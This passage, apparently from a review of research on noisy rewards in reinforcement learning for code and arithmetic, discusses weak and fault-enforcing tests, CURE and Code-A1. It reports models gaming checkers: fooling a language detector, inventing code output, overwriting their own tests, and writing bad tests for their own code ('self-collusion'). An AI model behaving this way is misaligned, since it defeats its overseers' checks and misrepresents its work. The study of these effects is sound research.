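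In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. They trained two models on sums of long decimal numbers, where the correct answer is always known, and varied the rule for giving rewards. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory predicts, and so did systematic false failures that the model could learn to avoid. For instance, when the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

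Systematic false passes were more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the model began writing code with made-up output, and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that one model finished at 0.6% accuracy with this rule and 85.6% with a correct checker. Accuracy was 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer that contained "Certainly", because the model could add that word and still do the arithmetic properly.

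Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the untrained model already shows the behaviour that earns the false reward, and by whether answers with that behaviour are better or worse than its other answers. Behaviour that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse if it is common and usually dies out if it is rare. The initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer caused fewer false passes at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results.

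By this reasoning, the test that expects 55 is more dangerous than the one that expects 46. Models often confuse `>` with `>=`, so a group of attempts will often contain a program that earns the false reward, but few programs will return 46. The invalid test is closer to another case that Egashira and colleagues describe, in which a checker rejects every answer in some area, so the model can learn nothing there.

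The arithmetic experiments are only partly comparable to code, because the same trick worked on every arithmetic problem, whereas a wrong test affects only its own problem. The danger would be greater if a test writer made the same mistake throughout a training set, for example by misreading "or more" in hundreds of specifications. A general preference for `>` would earn extra reward across many problems. None of these experiments tested that case.

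Zhu and Kang, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, ran an experiment in mathematics that more closely resembles fault-enforcing tests. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all were. A mathematical correction for noisy rewards failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the answers.

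Repeated errors may also encourage cheating. If a test contradicts the specification, a model can pass it only by writing the wrong program or by interfering with the test. Haeri observed a model rewriting its duration formatter to match wrong expected values. Invalid tests also make honest reward scarce, and Gupta and Joshi report that models able to overwrite their own tests learned to do so most readily under that condition.

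### Training runs with bad tests

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both kinds of error in a large training run for code. A program earned a reward of 1 only if it passed every test within the time limit. The researchers carefully selected 8,520 contest problems, then added problems with known defects.

To study false failures, researchers added training problems whose official solution failed some of the tests, or whose tests they could not verify. Accuracy on the evaluation problems stopped improving early. The researchers' explanation is that the model no longer used correct algorithms that had earned no reward, even on similar problems that needed them. To study false passes, they added problems with weak tests, some from another project's training set. Accuracy dropped suddenly midway through training, perhaps because the model had learned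 to ignore special cases or write slow brute-force solutions.

This is the most direct evidence that bad tests harm a coding model, but the paper shows it only as curves, without final numbers. The added problems may also have differed from the originals in other ways, such as difficulty, and nobody knows how many of the unverified tests were wrong.

A smaller and more tightly controlled experiment found almost no harm from weak tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems. One version's reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from about 105 stricter tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang specified the main analysis in advance.

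The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained with them was only 0.20 points worse on held-out problems, with a 90% interval from 0.74 worse to 0.42 better. Results were similar for two other small models.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the stricter ones. About 48% were definitely wrong, while many of the others failed because of quirks in the stricter tests. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and the share of false passes did not grow during training. The original tests seem to have rewarded existing bugs without teaching the model to produce more of them.

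The two results are compatible if the damage appears only in longer runs, with larger models, or on harder problems, where a shortcut saves more effort. Zhang trained for 400 steps and draws no conclusions about longer runs or other scales. Neither experiment measured the effect of fault-enforcing tests separately. A weak test doesn't reduce a correct program's reward, so a small loss from weak tests doesn't imply a small loss from tests that require a wrong answer, such as 55.

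A check that takes little compute can find weak test suites before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. This count predicted where false passes would occur during training (rank correlation 0.80). The check requires a second, better suite, and having a model write it can replace false passes with false failures. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of software-repair tasks in which 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to close gaps in test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

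### Generated tests that trained a model well

Generated tests have also worked about as well as true ones. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. They then had a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way write tests for a different model, Qwen2.5 14B, which they trained on the results for 150 steps. Qwen improved about as much at writing both programs and tests as it did when trained with the benchmark's own tests.

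The test writer's accuracy ranged from 65.8% to 86.8% across five benchmarks. Even at 86.8%, a correct program would pass sixteen tests only about 10% of the time if errors were independent. CURE doesn't require a program to pass every test. It scores programs by the number of tests they pass, so a test that every program fails doesn't change their ranking.

The paper includes a theorem about when this kind of scoring works. Let *u* be the test accuracy, *s* the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *w* the chance that it passes a wrong test. The theorem assumes that the tests are independent and that a correct program always fails a wrong test. As the number of tests grows, the correct program is then certain to outscore the wrong one if and only if

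μ = *u*(1 − *s*) − (1 − *u*)*w* > 0

The first term is the share of tests that are fault-revealing, and the second is the share that are fault-enforcing. Weak and invalid tests cancel out. This is a more exact version of the condition by Xu and colleagues described earlier, which counted every wrong test as favouring the wrong program.

The condition is easy to meet for obvious bugs, which most correct tests catch, but harder for subtle ones. If one test in ten expects 50 for the basket [20, 30] and two expect 55, μ is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and the faulty program scores higher even though 80% of the tests are correct. In Charoosaei's experiment, where the model saw the faulty code, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones in all three projects, so scoring programs by those tests would have favoured the faulty code.

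CURE's test writer was in a much better position, because it had learned from true tests. During its own training on about 4,500 contest problems, the system used the benchmark's tests to decide which of the model's programs were correct, and then scored each generated test by how it treated them:

| Generated test | Its reward |
|---|---|
| Passes on every correct program | The number of wrong programs that fail it |
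| Fails on at least one correct program | Minus the number of wrong programs that pass it |

CURE gave fault-revealing tests a positive reward, fault-enforcing tests a negative reward, and weak or invalid tests no reward. With a simpler reward, given to any test that all the correct programs passed, wrong programs passed 14.7% of the wrong tests, compared with 9.1% under CURE's reward.

CURE shows that a model can learn to write useful tests from one set of true tests and then provide rewards without needing more true tests. It doesn't show that an untrained test writer would do as well. A rise in scores also doesn't prove that the rewards were accurate. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and the effect was much weaker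 in other model families. It would be useful for comparisons like CURE's to include a run with random rewards, especially if they train a Qwen model.

### When one model writes both the code and the tests

A model that earns reward when its own programs pass its own tests has an incentive to write bad tests. If it writes the faulty `total`, it earns the full reward with a test that expects 100 for [100] or one that expects 55 for [20, 30]. It would lose the reward if it wrote the correct threshold test.

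In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this self-collusion. Earlier systems avoided it by hiding the code from the model while it wrote the tests, but such tests are less likely to target the bugs in a particular program. Code-A1 uses one model to write programs and another to read them and write tests. The first gets a higher reward when its programs pass, and the second when they fail.

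Opposing rewards create a new problem because the test writer can most easily make a program fail by expecting the wrong answer. Every correct version of `total` would fail a test that expects 1,000 for every basket. Code-A1 prevents this by running each generated input on a reference solution. If the expected value is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference solution's output before testing any programs. Half of the test writer's reward depends on the share of its tests that were valid as written. A miscalculation therefore lowers the test writer's reward but does not affect the reward of the model that writes the code.

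With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this method worked at least as well as training on tests written by people. But it needs a reference solution for each of its 9,688 training problems, because the reference solution is still the oracle. The test writer contributes inputs likely to expose bugs.
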